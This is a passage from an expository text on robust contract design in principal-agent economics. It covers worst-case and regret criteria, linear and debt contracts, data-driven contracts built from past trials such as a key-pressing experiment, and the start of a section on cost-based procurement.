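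Martin Weitzman worked out in 1979 how someone who keeps all the proceeds should search. Each project has an index r, which solves

c = E[max(y − r, 0)],

so the searcher is indifferent between keeping a sure r and paying c to see whether the project yields more. He explores projects in descending order of their indices and stops when his best result exceeds every index that remains. A project that costs 25 and yields 200 half the time has an index of 150, because 0.5 × (200 − 150) = 25.

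Suppose this is the project the principal knows. She offers to keep the first 150 of any result and give the agent the rest. He gets 50 for success, which on average just covers his cost. If he has no other projects, she gets the whole surplus of 75. No contract can guarantee her more than 75.

The agent's unknown projects cannot hurt the principal. A result of 150 or less pays him nothing, so it gives him no reason to stop before he has tried the known project. If he stops at a higher result, she gets 150. The argument assumes that an indifferent agent tries the known project, but Durandard and colleagues show that the principal can get arbitrarily close to 75 without that assumption by changing the contract slightly.

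A quarter share also pays 50 for an output of 200, but it guarantees her nothing. If the agent has a free project that always yields 10, he will choose it, because it earns him 2.5 while his pay from the known project only covers its cost. The best linear contract is a half share. It guarantees her 50, because the agent will choose a free project with a sure output over the known one only if that output is more than 100, which leaves her more than 50.

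In Carroll's model, a bonus of 50 for success is useless, because the agent would choose any free gamble with a small chance of success over high effort. When the agent can search, he tries the gamble first and moves on to the known project if it fails, so gambles can only help the principal. She instead has to guard against a safe, mediocre result that ends the search early.

Other contracts also guarantee 75. Durandard and colleagues prove that a contract does so if and only if it never pays more than the amount by which the result exceeds 75 and pays exactly 25 on average for the known project. For example, the principal could pay half of everything above 100, or everything above 75 up to a cap of 50. The paper argues that simple debt suits an agent who can try the same project repeatedly, a share above a threshold suits a principal who must also exert effort, and a cap suits a risk-averse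 agent.

Neither a menu nor a lottery can improve the guarantee, because the principal already gets the full surplus when Nature adds nothing. If she knows several of the agent's projects, she cannot always secure the full surplus, but she should still pay nothing for the lowest results.

### What the linear cases share

| What the principal does not know | Best contract | Feature of the model responsible |
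|---|---|---|
| Which other actions the agent has | Share of output | The agent may have any free gamble |
| How output is spread around known averages | Share of output | Only a straight line costs the same for every spread |
| What else the members of a team can do | Fixed shares of team output | Members may be able to harm one another |
| What else the agent can do and what the supervisor knows | Share of output | The supervisor may aim for an unknown action |
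| What else the agent can do, with a supervisor who knows no more than she does | Sometimes pay only for the top output | She can predict what the supervisor will aim for |
| How the agent thinks output is spread | Share above a threshold, or a plain share if the range is wide | His beliefs do not change what she expects to pay |
| Which other projects the agent can explore | Debt or a similar contract | A failed gamble does not end the search |

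Affine contracts can be optimal even without a rich set of unknowns. Zhang (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Principal Agent Problems and Optimality of Contracts*, places no restriction on the principal's uncertainty about which type of agent she faces. Affine contracts are then optimal if the surplus is a convex function and one type of agent is both the least productive and the least efficient. One of Zhang's examples is an orchestra whose quality depends on its weakest player.

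In most of the linear results, though, Nature can exploit any bend in the pay schedule. If pay rises faster at the top, the agent may have a gamble that occasionally produces high output. If pay flattens out, he may have a safe action that earns most of the pay for a modest output. A linear schedule avoids both problems because the agent's expected pay then depends only on expected output. Walton and Carroll show that when Richness is weakened in a particular way, the best contract may be concave, so that pay rises more slowly as output increases.

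A bend can be worth having when the principal can rule out the situations in which it would be exploited. She might know that output cannot go far above its average, that the supervisor has no private knowledge, or that the agent will return to the known project if a gamble fails. If she is wrong about any of these, she can lose more from the bend than she hoped to gain. In Rosenthal's example, paying the agent everything above 80 earns her 5 more than the linear contract if output cannot exceed 160, but guarantees her 35 less if it can reach 250.

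## How much does the principal lose by not knowing the costs?

Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, gave an early exact answer for quadratic costs. A landlord lets a farmer work her land and sees only the harvest y. The farmer's effort cost is y²/(2k), where k is larger for a farmer who produces more easily. The landlord does not know k.

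If the farmer keeps a share α of the harvest, he produces until one more unit would cost him α. The marginal cost is y/k, so he stops at y = αk and the landlord gets

(1 − α)·α·k.

The principal's payoff is largest at a share of α = 1/2 whatever k is, so she does not need to know k to choose the best share. She then earns k/4.

The land can create a surplus of at most k/2, from a harvest of k. The half share gives the landlord exactly half of this maximum, k/4, and the farmer a quarter of it, k/8. The remaining k/8 is lost because the farmer produces only half the efficient harvest. A landlord who knew k could take practically the whole surplus by paying k/2 for a harvest of k and nothing for a smaller one.

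Every contract has a worst-case payoff of zero because k could be arbitrarily small, so the payoff guarantee doesn't help choose between contracts. Hurwicz and Shapiro therefore use their worst-case ratio, adapted from Leonard Savage's regret.

### Why no other contract secures half

The highest possible worst-case ratio is one half, and only the half share achieves it, even if the landlord may use bonuses, kinks and jumps. Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977), a discussion paper with the same title, gives the full proof. The proof is short for a smooth contract w that pays nothing when there is no harvest and under which every harvest is chosen by some farmer.

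A farmer who chooses y has equated his marginal pay w′(y) with his marginal cost y/k, so k = y/w′(y). The landlord's ratio with this farmer is then

(y − w(y))/(k/2) = 2·w′(y)·(1 − w(y)/y).

To do as well as the half share, she needs w′(y)·(1 − w(y)/y) to be at least 1/4 at every harvest. For tiny harvests, the marginal share w′(y) and the average share w(y)/y coincide, and s(1 − s) reaches 1/4 only at s = 1/2, so both start at a half. If the marginal share were ever below the average share, the product would be less than w′(y)·(1 − w′(y)), which is at most 1/4. So the marginal share is never below the average, which means the average share never falls as the harvest grows. Since the average share also stays below one, it approaches a limit, where the two shares coincide again and must equal a half. The average share therefore equals a half at every harvest.

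The result still holds if the landlord allows for any cost function, quadratic or not, whose marginal cost starts at zero and rises at a constant or increasing rate. If the cost is proportional to y³, for example, the half share gives the landlord 53 per cent of the surplus.

The guarantee does not hold for costs of other shapes. Suppose the first 10 units cost the farmer nothing, each further unit up to 1,000 costs him 0.6, and units beyond that cost more than they are worth. With a half share he stops at 10, and the landlord gets 5, compared with 406 if the costs were known. Extending the range of units that cost 0.6 brings the ratio of these two payoffs as close to zero as one likes.

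More knowledge about k also makes the half share a poor choice. If the landlord is sure that k is at most 100, she can pay half the harvest plus y²/400. This earns her 13.9 instead of 12.5 when k is 50, and never less than the half share for any k up to 100. She can also improve on the half share if she knows that k is above some minimum. If she knows the cost is proportional to y raised to a power β, the best share is 1/β. With cubic costs, a one-third share secures 58 per cent.

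### When the costs lie in a known set

Bernasconi and colleagues start from this kind of partial knowledge but drop the assumption about the shape of costs. The principal knows every action, its outcome distribution, and a set C that contains the agent's true list of costs. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the most that the cost of any one action can vary within C.

The cost-aware contract is a bad starting point, because a tiny error makes the agent switch to something much worse for her. Their remedy is to add to each payment a fraction λ of what the principal would have kept. If the original contract pays w(y) for an output worth y, the new one pays

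w(y) + λ·(y − w(y)).

Let a* be the action the agent would choose under the original contract if the costs were what the principal assumed, and let N(a) be her expected net reward from action a under that contract. Her estimate of each cost is wrong by at most δ. In the worst case, a* costs δ more than she thought and another action costs δ less, so under the original contract the agent could gain up to 2δ by switching.

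Under the new contract he also receives λ·N(a). If he still prefers a to a*, what he gives up must be no more than what he gains:

λ·(N(a*) − N(a)) ≤ 2δ.

The switch therefore costs the principal at most 2δ/λ in net reward. She also hands over a fraction λ of a net reward that is at most 1. Her total loss is at most

λ + 2δ/λ,

which is smallest at λ = √(2δ), where it equals 2√(2δ).

This compares her payoff with what she expected at the costs she assumed, whereas regret compares it with the best she could have done at the true costs. The two agree if she starts from the list in C that would be most profitable for her, because she could not then earn more at the true costs. Bernasconi and colleagues start from an arbitrary list, so their regret bound is twice as large, 4√(2δ).

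When δ is 0.01, the best λ is about 0.14 and the loss is at most 0.28. So a principal who knows every cost to within one per cent of her largest possible reward can be sure only that she will lose no more than 28 per cent of that reward, which is a weak guarantee.

In the running example, where success is worth 200, a δ of 0.01 means an uncertainty of 2 in the costs. If high effort costs between 25 and 27 and low effort is free, the bound allows a regret of up to 56.6, which is most of the 68.75 that the principal could earn at a cost of 25. The recipe raises the bonus from 62.5 to 81.9, which gives a regret of 9.7. If she instead offers 67.5, the right bonus for a cost of 27, her regret is 2.5.

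With only two actions, the principal can see which one will tempt the agent and pay just enough to keep the agent from choosing it. The recipe is meant for cases where she can't easily do that, because it works for any number of actions and doesn't require her to find the tempting one.

### Why the square root stays

A better method could improve the constant in this bound but not the square root. Bernasconi and colleagues give an example with two actions. A careful action yields 1 for certain and costs either 0 or δ. A careless action costs nothing and fails with probability √(2δ), which is about 14 per cent when δ is 0.01.

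When outcomes reveal little about effort, a small uncertainty about costs causes a disproportionately large loss. If care is free, the principal pays nothing and keeps 1. If care costs 0.01, she has to pay 0.071 for success, because a careless agent collects the payment almost as often as a careful one. If she doesn't know which is true, she can pay 0.071 when care is free or pay nothing when it costs 0.01, and her regret is 0.071 in both cases. That is seven times δ, the uncertainty about the cost. If δ were 0.0001, her regret would be 0.0071, or 71 times δ.

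If she tosses a coin between the two contracts, her regret falls to 0.035. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no scheme does better in this example, not even a menu of lotteries. So for δ = 0.01, the regret a principal must accept in the hardest cases is between 0.035 and 0.28.

In Carroll's model, lotteries raised the payoff guarantee but menus did not. When the principal minimizes regret, menus can help too. In the earlier example with a low-cost agent and a high-cost one, a menu of two contracts earned her 11 on average. If she knew which agent she faced, she could earn 17 from the low-cost one and 8 from the high-cost one. With the menu she earns 16 and 6, so its regret is 2, the larger of the two shortfalls. No single contract has a regret below 3. The menu helps because regret also includes what she forgoes when the agent has low costs, and sorting the agents recovers some of that.

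Menus of ordinary contracts do better than lotteries in some problems and worse in others. Bernasconi and colleagues construct a family of problems of each kind, and in both the difference is of order √δ.

A simple case shows how much a lottery can reduce the principal's regret when she knows almost nothing about the agent's cost. A task is worth 1 to her if the agent does it and nothing otherwise, and it may cost him anything from 0 to 1. The best single payment is 1/2, with which her regret can be as high as 1/2. She does better by drawing the payment x at random from 0 to about 0.63 with density 1/(1 − x), the same density as in the best lottery over shares. For any cost c up to 0.63, she then earns 0.63 − c on average, compared with 1 − c had she known the cost, so her regret is 1/e, or about 0.37. Bernasconi and colleagues allow only lotteries over finitely many payments, which can get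 arbitrarily close to this regret but cannot reach it.

A regret bound also protects a principal who later forms a prior over the costs. Whatever the probabilities of the costs in C, a principal who uses a contract with regret R earns on average at most R less than with the best Bayesian contract.

### Finding the contract

Minimising regret is APX-hard, in the sense explained earlier, even for a single contract without lotteries. Bernasconi and colleagues avoid this hardness in special cases. They replace C with a finite selection of cost lists, chosen so that every list in C is within ε of one of them. They find the best contract for this selection, then give the agent an extra fraction √(2ε) of the principal's net reward. This extra payment extends the contract to the lists they left out and adds at most 2√(2ε) to the regret.

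The amount of computation depends on how many cost lists are selected. Keeping the added regret below 0.05 requires an ε of about 0.0003. A few thousand lists are enough if the principal knows all costs up to a common factor, as when each action takes a known number of hours and only the hourly cost is in doubt. If five actions have costs that vary independently, the same precision requires a grid of more than 10¹⁷ lists.

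Oddly, the most elaborate contracts are the easiest to compute. When there are finitely many possible cost lists, Bernasconi and colleagues can find the best menu of lotteries quickly, because each list can have its own menu entry. A single contract must work for every list, so their method for finding the best one tries every combination of actions that the different agents might take.

### Agents who settle for less than their best

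The extra fraction of net reward also protects a principal who knows the costs but faces the careless agent of Bacchiocchi and colleagues, who may choose any action that gives him less than δ below his best utility. The argument is the same, except that the agent gives up at most δ instead of 2δ, so the best fraction is √δ, which gives their bound of 2√δ − δ. A principal who may have misjudged each cost by up to δ can treat the agent as careless by 2δ.

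The agent's freedom to do nothing also puts an upper limit on what the principal can earn. If he might settle for any action that leaves him within δ of his best payoff, a contract that earns her a positive amount has to give him a payoff of at least δ, since otherwise he might not work at all. She can therefore never earn more than the largest surplus minus δ.

Here the best contract is easy to compute. Suppose we fix the agent's best action and, among the actions he might settle for, the one that is worst for the principal. Every other action must then either leave the agent at least δ worse off than his best action or be no worse for the principal than that worst action. Which condition is easier to meet depends only on the action's total surplus, so once the principal has ranked the actions by surplus, she has a short series of linear programs to solve. With ten actions, there are 1,100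 programs in all. Unlike in the problem with unknown costs, she has only one list of costs to plan for, however careless the agent is.

### How far a share of output can fall short

The recipe adds a share of output to the contract, but a share alone does not achieve a regret of order √δ. Even a principal who knows the costs exactly may lose a lot by using a linear contract, and that loss does not shrink as δ goes to zero. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* shows how large it can be.

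With n actions, the best linear contract earns the principal at least 1/n of the largest possible surplus. As the agent's share rises from zero to one, he switches to a more productive action whenever he becomes indifferent between it and his current one. He gains nothing from the switch itself, so the principal gets the whole increase in surplus, and her payoff at that share is at least as large as the increase. When his share reaches one, he takes the action with the largest surplus. That surplus is the sum of the free action's surplus and the increases from each switch, at most n terms in all. At least one term is 1/n of the total or more, and the principal can earn at least that much by choosing the corresponding share.

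The bound is tight. In the table, each action leads to its output for certain.

| Output | Agent's cost | Surplus | Share needed | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 1 |

A linear contract earns the principal 1, whichever action she aims for. If she instead pays 996.3 for an output of 1,000 and nothing for any other output, she earns 3.7. Spacing the outputs further apart brings the ratio of these earnings as close to 4 as one likes, and with n actions as close to n. In other cases with n actions, the best contract earns up to n − 1 times as much as any contract, even a nonlinear one, whose pay never falls as output rises.

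A linear contract can do this badly only when there are many actions, outputs and costs both span an extreme range, and the costs nearly equal the outputs. If every action yields between 50 and just under 100 on average, a linear contract secures at least half of the surplus, however many actions there are. In general, the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the range of average outputs, and likewise with the logarithm of the range of costs.

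These bounds assume that the principal picks the best share, which requires knowing the costs. She can offer the half share of Hurwicz and Shapiro without knowing them. It secures half of the surplus even though their farmer has infinitely many actions, because quadratic costs rule out patterns like the one in the table.

### Guarantee, ratio or regret?

The payoff guarantee is the most cautious of these criteria, and it is sometimes too cautious to be useful. It ranks all contracts equally both for the landlord and for the task that may cost anything up to 1.

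When high effort costs between 20 and 70, the principal maximises her worst-case ratio by paying no bonus, just as she did when maximising her guarantee. Minimising regret led to a bonus of 116.7, although regret also compares her with someone who knows the costs. If she offers any bonus from 50 up to 160, the cost may be just too high for that bonus to induce effort. The agent then shirks, and she earns only a fifth of what she could have earned had she known the cost. With no bonus, she always earns at least 27 per cent of that amount. Regret gives less weight to shirking at high costs because it measures the loss in money, which is smaller when the cost is high.

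Both comparisons also depend on which contracts the informed principal can offer. A landlord who offers the half share earns as much as one who knows k but can offer only shares, and half as much as one who knows k and can offer any contract. It is unclear which benchmark is right for a landlord who would never risk offering an all-or-nothing contract.

Minimising regret also requires a reliable cost set, because even costs that the principal thinks very unlikely can change the contract she offers. If costs in the running example could range from 0 to 70 instead of 20 to 70, the regret-minimising bonus would fall from 116.7 to 88.9. Agents with costs between 35.6 and 46.7 would then stop working hard, only because the principal allowed for costs below 20. The contract with the best guarantee would not change, since it depends only on the highest possible cost.

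## Can data on past behaviour replace knowledge of costs?

A principal who cannot observe the agent's costs may still have records of what the agent did under earlier contracts. Each choice limits what those costs can be, because the agent would have chosen differently if they had been much higher or lower. Economists call this inference revealed preference.

### What two bonuses reveal

Suppose the principal in the running example has offered a bonus of 50 on many projects and a bonus of 100 on many others. One project in ten succeeded with the lower bonus, and half succeeded with the higher one. She does not know what either way of working costs the agent.

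At a bonus of 50, the more successful way of working would have raised his expected pay by 0.4 × 50 = 20. He did not choose it, so it costs him at least 20 more. At a bonus of 100, it raised his expected pay by 40 and he did choose it, so it costs him at most 40 more. The true difference, 25, lies in this range.

The principal now has a bound on the agent's costs without having observed them. If she puts this bound, b = 40, into the formula for a cost-robust contract, she gets 40/0.4 = 100, the bonus she already pays. To find out whether a smaller bonus would be enough, she has to try one. If the agent still works hard for a bonus of 70, the bound falls to 28.

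The principal's records also protect her against actions she doesn't know about. In Carroll's model, a bonus of 100 guarantees her only 25, because the agent might have a costless action that he prefers to high effort. If she has seen him work hard for that bonus, she knows he has no such action, and she can count on 50 as long as his options stay the same.

### One past contract

Antic and Georgiadis (2022), in *Robust Contracts*, turn this reasoning into a general model. The principal has offered K contracts and knows the distribution of output that the agent chose under each. She also knows that he can produce zero output at zero cost. She does not know the cost of any other action, or which actions he has besides these. She judges a new contract by her worst-case payoff over all the actions and costs consistent with his past choices.

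If the principal has tried only one contract, she should keep it. Suppose she has always paid a bonus of 75 and half the projects succeeded, which leaves her 62.5 on average. The agent's cost could be as high as 37.5, his entire expected pay, in which case any cut would make him stop working. If she raises the bonus, he may do exactly what he did before, and she would pay more for it.

With more than two possible outputs, the principal could also rearrange the payments so that the observed behaviour earns the agent the same on average. The new contract must then pay more for some output than the old one did. The agent might have a costless action that he ignored before but would now choose because it has a small chance of producing that output.

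An upper limit on the cost helps the principal only if it is very low. Antic and Georgiadis show that she should switch to Carroll's linear contract in that case. In the example, no share of output can guarantee her more than 62.5 unless she is sure that high effort costs less than about 4.4.

### Two or more past contracts

Data on two past contracts can be enough to find a better one. In *Data-Driven Contract Design*, Burkett and Rosenthal (2024), who studied the same problem independently, give an example where output is 0, 30 or 60 and the principal has tried a steep contract and a flat one.

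| Contract | Pay for 30 | Pay for 60 | What the agent produced | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 4 | 56 | 30 or 60 with equal chances | 15 |
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 60 a quarter of the time, otherwise nothing | 10 |

Here, "careful" work means what the agent did under the steep contract, and "careless" work means what he did under the flat one. He chose careful work under the steep contract, where it paid him 30 on average and careless work paid 14, so careful work costs him at most 16 more. He chose careless work under the flat contract, where careful work paid 20 and careless work paid 5, so careful work costs him at least 15 more. Working carefully under the flat contract would therefore raise his average pay by 15 and his costs by at most 16, leaving him at most 1 worse off. The principal would then keep 45 − 20 = 25.

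The principal can make up for this loss by giving him, on top of the flat contract, a share α of what she would have kept. Bernasconi and colleagues used the same device to limit regret. The agent may still have other actions, but none of them can earn him more than careless work does under the flat contract, or he would have chosen it. So none can earn him more than 1 above careful work. He will switch to an action that leaves the principal a net reward of N under the flat contract only if

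α·(25 − N) ≤ 1.

She therefore keeps at least (1 − α)·(25 − 1/α). This lower bound is largest at α = 1/5, where it equals 16, which is more than she earned from either old contract. The new contract pays 22 for an output of 30 and 28 for an output of 60. If the agent has no other actions, he works carefully and she keeps 20.

In general, let φ be the width of the range that the agent's choices leave for the cost difference, here 16 − 15 = 1, and let N* be what the principal would like to keep, here 25. The guarantee is

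(√N* − √φ)²,

which is Carroll's formula with φ in place of the cost. Antic and Georgiadis prove that, with two past contracts, the best choice is either the more profitable of the two or one of them with a share added in this way.

Adding a share is the same as mixing the old contract with one that gives the agent all the output. With more than two past contracts, the best contract is still a mixture of this kind, but it may include several of the old ones. Burkett and Rosenthal construct a case with four past contracts, the most profitable of which earned the principal 2. The best contract built on a single old one guarantees the principal 4, and a mixture of two old ones with a share added guarantees 4.375. Finding the best mixture is a hard optimisation problem, for which Antic and Georgiadis use a randomised search.

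How much the principal learns depends on which contracts she has tried. If the steep contract had paid 60 for the top output and nothing for the middle one, the agent's choices would have revealed a cost difference of exactly 15, and the guarantee would have been 25. She learns much less if she has tried only contracts that pay a share of output. Both papers prove that no new contract then guarantees more than the best of the old ones. At a share between two that she has tried, the agent might still produce no more than he did at the lower one. A firm that has varied only its commission rate therefore cannot use its records to find a contract with a better guarantee, although Carroll's theorem implies that a principal with no records should offer a commission.

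The records may also be inconsistent. In another of Burkett and Rosenthal's examples, three choices imply that action A costs more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. No costs fit all three choices, so either the agent was not maximising his pay net of cost or his options changed between contracts.

Most firms would pool records from many different workers. Burkett and Rosenthal prove that differences among workers have no effect on the guarantee, although Antic and Georgiadis expect them to strengthen the case for keeping an old contract. For any mixed workforce, one can imagine a single worker whose actions and costs are the workforce's averages and whose choices would produce the same records. The proof requires that the workers who receive the new contract come from the same population as those in the records.

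### Seven ways to pay for pressing keys

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort*, ran an experiment that is well suited to testing these methods. They recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each participant had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn as often as possible, earning one point per pair. DellaVigna and Pope paid everyone a dollar and randomly assigned each person to one of 18 conditions, seven of which differed only in how much money the points earned.

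| Pay on top of the dollar | Average points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 |

DellaVigna and Pope also asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of most conditions. The tiny payment of 1 cent per 1,000 points raised effort by 24 per cent, but the experts had expected it, on average, to reduce effort by 12 per cent because it would weaken people's willingness to work for its own sake.

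Antic and Georgiadis treated each of the 127 subsets of these seven contracts as the contracts a principal had already tried. For each subset, they looked for the contract with the best guarantee, assuming a point was worth between 0.05 cents and 1 cent to her. In every case, it was the most profitable of the contracts already tried.

Part of this result followed from theory alone, which covers 10 of the 21 pairs because five of the seven contracts pay a constant rate per point, counting a rate of zero. The rest reflects how little extra pay raised output. Suppose a point is worth 0.2 cents and the principal has tried paying 1 cent and 4 cents per 100 points. She keeps 386 cents per worker at the lower rate and 341 at the higher. If workers produced the higher rate's 2,132 points at the lower rate, she would keep 405, so she can gain at most about 20 cents. But the extra 103 points could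 cost a worker anywhere between 1 and 4 cents to produce, and the best contract for inducing them guarantees her only 337.

Antic and Georgiadis suggest this may be why firms rarely experiment with pay. This explanation holds only if managers judge contracts by the worst case, which the experiment did not test.

### Using one trial to improve a contract

A principal can learn much more from the same experiment if she is willing to assume that workers respond smoothly to pay, as Georgiadis and Powell (2022) do in *A/B Contracts*. In their model, the agent chooses effort on a continuous scale, measured by the average output it produces, and the principal knows how risk-averse he is. She gives some workers the current contract and others a test contract, much as a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors.

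Consider a firm that pays a commission α per sale, earns m per sale before commission, and sells a items per worker on average. A small increase in the commission changes its profit per worker at the rate

(m − α)·da/dα − a.

The firm knows everything here except da/dα, the response of sales to the commission, and a trial measures it.

The firm might prefer a different change, such as a bonus for large orders, and it doesn't need another trial to evaluate one. The agent raises his effort until the pay he gains from a little more effort equals what it costs him. Georgiadis and Powell call this gain his marginal incentive. Any two small changes that raise it equally have the same effect on his effort. By comparing outputs under the two contracts, A and B, the firm can estimate how a unit of extra effort shifts the probability of each output x:

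h(x) = (f_B(x) − f_A(x))/(a_B − a_A),

where f_A and f_B are the output distributions and a_A and a_B their averages. The marginal incentive of any contract w is then the sum of v(w(x))·h(x) over all outputs, where v is the agent's utility from money. The trial also shows how much effort rose when the marginal incentive did, so the firm can predict the effect of any small change.

For larger changes, Georgiadis and Powell also assume that extra effort always shifts the probabilities in the same way, and that a 1 per cent rise in the marginal incentive raises effort by a fixed percentage. For a risk-neutral agent paid a constant rate per point, the marginal incentive is that rate. In the key-pressing experiment, raising the rate from 1 to 4 cents per 100 points raised the average score by 5 per cent. Extrapolating from this gives predicted averages of 2,203 points at 10 cents and 1,869 at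 a tenth of a cent, compared with actual averages of 2,175 and 1,883.

Georgiadis and Powell repeated this exercise with pairs of piece rates and with the pair of bonuses, and their predictions for the other conditions were off by 1.6 per cent on average. That error is not especially small, given that average scores in the different conditions were only about 6 per cent apart. When they paired a piece rate with a bonus, the worst error was 10.7 per cent. The model assumes that participants choose their effort once, at the start, but they could see their score as they worked, and under the bonuses many finished just above 2,000 points.

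They then used each trial to design a new contract that would leave workers at least as well off as the old one. On average, these contracts would have achieved 68 per cent of the possible increase in profit, and 75 per cent in a second experiment with a data-entry task. But nobody worked under the new contracts. Georgiadis and Powell calculated both the profits and the best possible contract from a model fitted to all the conditions. The 68 per cent therefore measures how well data from two conditions can replace data from all seven.

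A principal who plans for the worst case would never change her contract because of these data, while one who assumes a smooth response would expect about two thirds of the possible gain. The smooth response is the better assumption for this task, since scores rose steadily with the piece rate and scores at one pair of rates closely predicted scores at the others. That assumption is riskier where workers can switch to a quite different way of doing the job.

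### Learning from one agent to the next

Antic and Georgiadis take the records as given, but a principal who hires repeatedly can choose contracts partly for what she will learn from them. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, studies a principal who hires a series of agents, one per period. As in Carroll's model, she knows some of the actions available to them and guards against others she does not know. After each period she learns which action the agent took and what it cost. Liu admits that this is a strong assumption and defends it by supposing that the principal watches each agent repeat his action many times.

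What she can infer about the next agent depends on how his options relate to those of earlier agents. Liu considers three possibilities:

- **Independent technology.** Each agent may have completely different unknown actions.
- **Advancing technology.** Later agents have every action that earlier ones had, and perhaps new ones.
- **Constant technology.** All agents have the same actions.

Suppose the principal in the running example offers the half share in the first of two periods. The table shows what she can guarantee herself in the second period, depending on what the first agent did.

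| Technology | First agent took high effort | First agent used a free method that succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 25 |
| Advancing | 25 | 80 |
| Constant | 50 | 80 |

If the free method remains available, the principal can pay the next agent almost nothing and keep nearly all of the 80 it yields. If the first agent worked hard, knowing this helps her only under constant technology, where his choice shows that the next agent has no option he would prefer to hard work.

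Liu proves that with independent technology the principal should offer Carroll's linear contract every time. With advancing technology, a linear contract is best in every period, whatever she offered before. With constant technology, a linear contract is best as long as all her earlier contracts were linear. If any of them was non-linear, her best option may be to repeat it, or to add to it a share of what she would have kept under it, as in the example with the steep and flat contracts.

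The chance to learn also changes the share of output the principal should offer the agent. In Liu's analysis of two periods and one known action, the principal should start with a higher share than Carroll's when technology is advancing, because this makes it harder for good actions to stay hidden. When technology is constant, she should start with a lower share than Carroll's, because she may want to reuse the contract and would then keep more of the output. Liu does not let the principal draw shares at random, although doing so raises the guarantee when there is only one period.

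### Long relationships

When one agent stays for many periods, the principal can use his record to get around limited liability. Sylvain Chassang's calibrated contracts, introduced in 2013, do this for an investor who hires a money manager. Ideally, the manager would take the same fixed share of any gain or loss. If he shares only in the gains, he may gamble. On average, a bet with equal chances of winning or losing 100 returns nothing, but it earns a manager with a 20 per cent share 10.

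Limited liability prevents the investor from charging the manager for losses. Under a calibrated contract, she keeps a running account of what he would have earned if he had shared them, and adjusts his pay and the amount of money he manages to track that account. She also limits how long old losses count against him, because a manager with large accumulated losses would otherwise have no reason to work. Chassang proves that, over a long relationship, the investor does nearly as well per period as with the ideal linear contract, whatever process generates the returns. The method needs many periods and a manager who cares about the distant ones.

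Camara, Hartline and Johnsen consider an agent who is also learning. Conditions that affect the outcome change from one round to the next, and neither party has a prior over them. The paper assumes only that the agent has no regret, meaning that over many rounds he could not have gained much by consistently replacing one of his actions with another. The principal forecasts the conditions from past rounds and offers a contract that suits the forecast, adjusted so that it still works if the agent's response is slightly suboptimal. In the long run she does almost as well as with the best fixed contract chosen in hindsight. The method still relies on knowledge of costs, because the principal knows what the agent earns from each action under each set of conditions.

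A learning agent also makes revealed preference less reliable. Suppose the agent in the example with the steep and flat contracts accepts any action that gives him within 0.5 of his best payoff, like the careless agent of Bacchiocchi and colleagues. Under the flat contract, careful work might then leave him 2 worse off than his best alternative would, instead of 1. He might again settle for 0.5 less than his best under the new contract, so the 1 in the condition for switching becomes 2.5. The guarantee of the best new contract falls from 16 to 11.7, which is less than the 15 the principal was already earning.

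### How trials can mislead

An agent who knows that the principal is testing him has a reason to hide how low his costs are. Suppose his bonus is 75 and she tries 70. During the trial, he earns 10 after costs if he works hard and 7 if he shirks. If he works hard, she will keep the bonus at 70, and he will earn 2.5 less in every later period than he did at 75. If he shirks, he gives up 3 once but gets the old bonus back, so he is better off after two later periods. The principal concludes that high effort costs at least 28, when it actually costs 25.

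Workers may hold back if their output now affects their future pay, which economists call the ratchet effect. Georgiadis and Powell suggest basing decisions on the combined output of many workers, so that each has little influence on future pay and little reason to hold back. Workers may also resent colleagues on a better contract, and assigning whole teams to the same contract can help.

Even workers who are not acting strategically may respond to a new contract differently at first than they do later. Jayaraman, Ray and de Véricourt (2014), in *Anatomy of a Contract Change*, studied an Indian tea plantation where the basic wage rose while piece rates fell or stayed the same. Pluckers' output rose by 20 to 80 per cent in the following month, but the increase disappeared over the next few months. A manager who stopped the trial after a month would have concluded that weaker incentives raise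 output.

The way a scheme is presented also affects behaviour, but a revealed-preference calculation treats two schemes as identical if they pay the same after every result. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly varied how 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses. Some got the money in advance and had to return it if they missed their targets. The estimates are imprecise but suggest a substantial loss from paying in advance, partly because it encouraged dealers to game the targets. In the key-pressing experiment, where there was little to game, a similar scheme raised effort slightly more than an ordinary bonus, though the difference was not statistically significant.

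The number of observations also matters, because these methods treat the measured distributions as exact. With 100 projects at each of the two bonuses in the running example, the rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06. The upper limit of 40 on the cost of high effort could therefore be wrong by 10.

Larger samples do not reveal actions that the agent never had a reason to use. Suppose the principal has tried bonuses of 40 and 80, and the agent also knows the shortcut that costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.3. He chooses low effort at 40 and high effort at 80, so the shortcut never appears in her records. She can infer that any action with a success probability of 0.3 must cost him at least 8, because otherwise he would have used it at 40, but this does not rule out the shortcut. If she now tries a bonus of 70, the shortcut earns him 11 and high effort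 10, so he takes the shortcut and her payoff falls from 60 to 39.

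## What if the final bill can be checked but the effort behind it cannot?

We have assumed so far that the principal cannot reimburse the agent, because no court could verify his costs. But when a government buys warships or regulates a water company, its auditors can often establish what the job cost by inspecting the supplier's accounts. They still cannot tell whether the supplier could have done it for less with more effort.

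Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, modelled this problem, which economists call cost-based procurement. The principal is a buyer who needs one unit of a good, and the agent is the supplier. If he makes no effort to economise, the good costs him β to produce, which is his innate cost. Effort e lowers the bill to

C = β − e,

but it also costs him ψ(e) in trouble that never appears in the accounts. The buyer sees C, but not β or e. She pays the bill plus a fee y, so he earns y − ψ(e), and she wants C + y to be as low as possible on average.

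### Two suppliers

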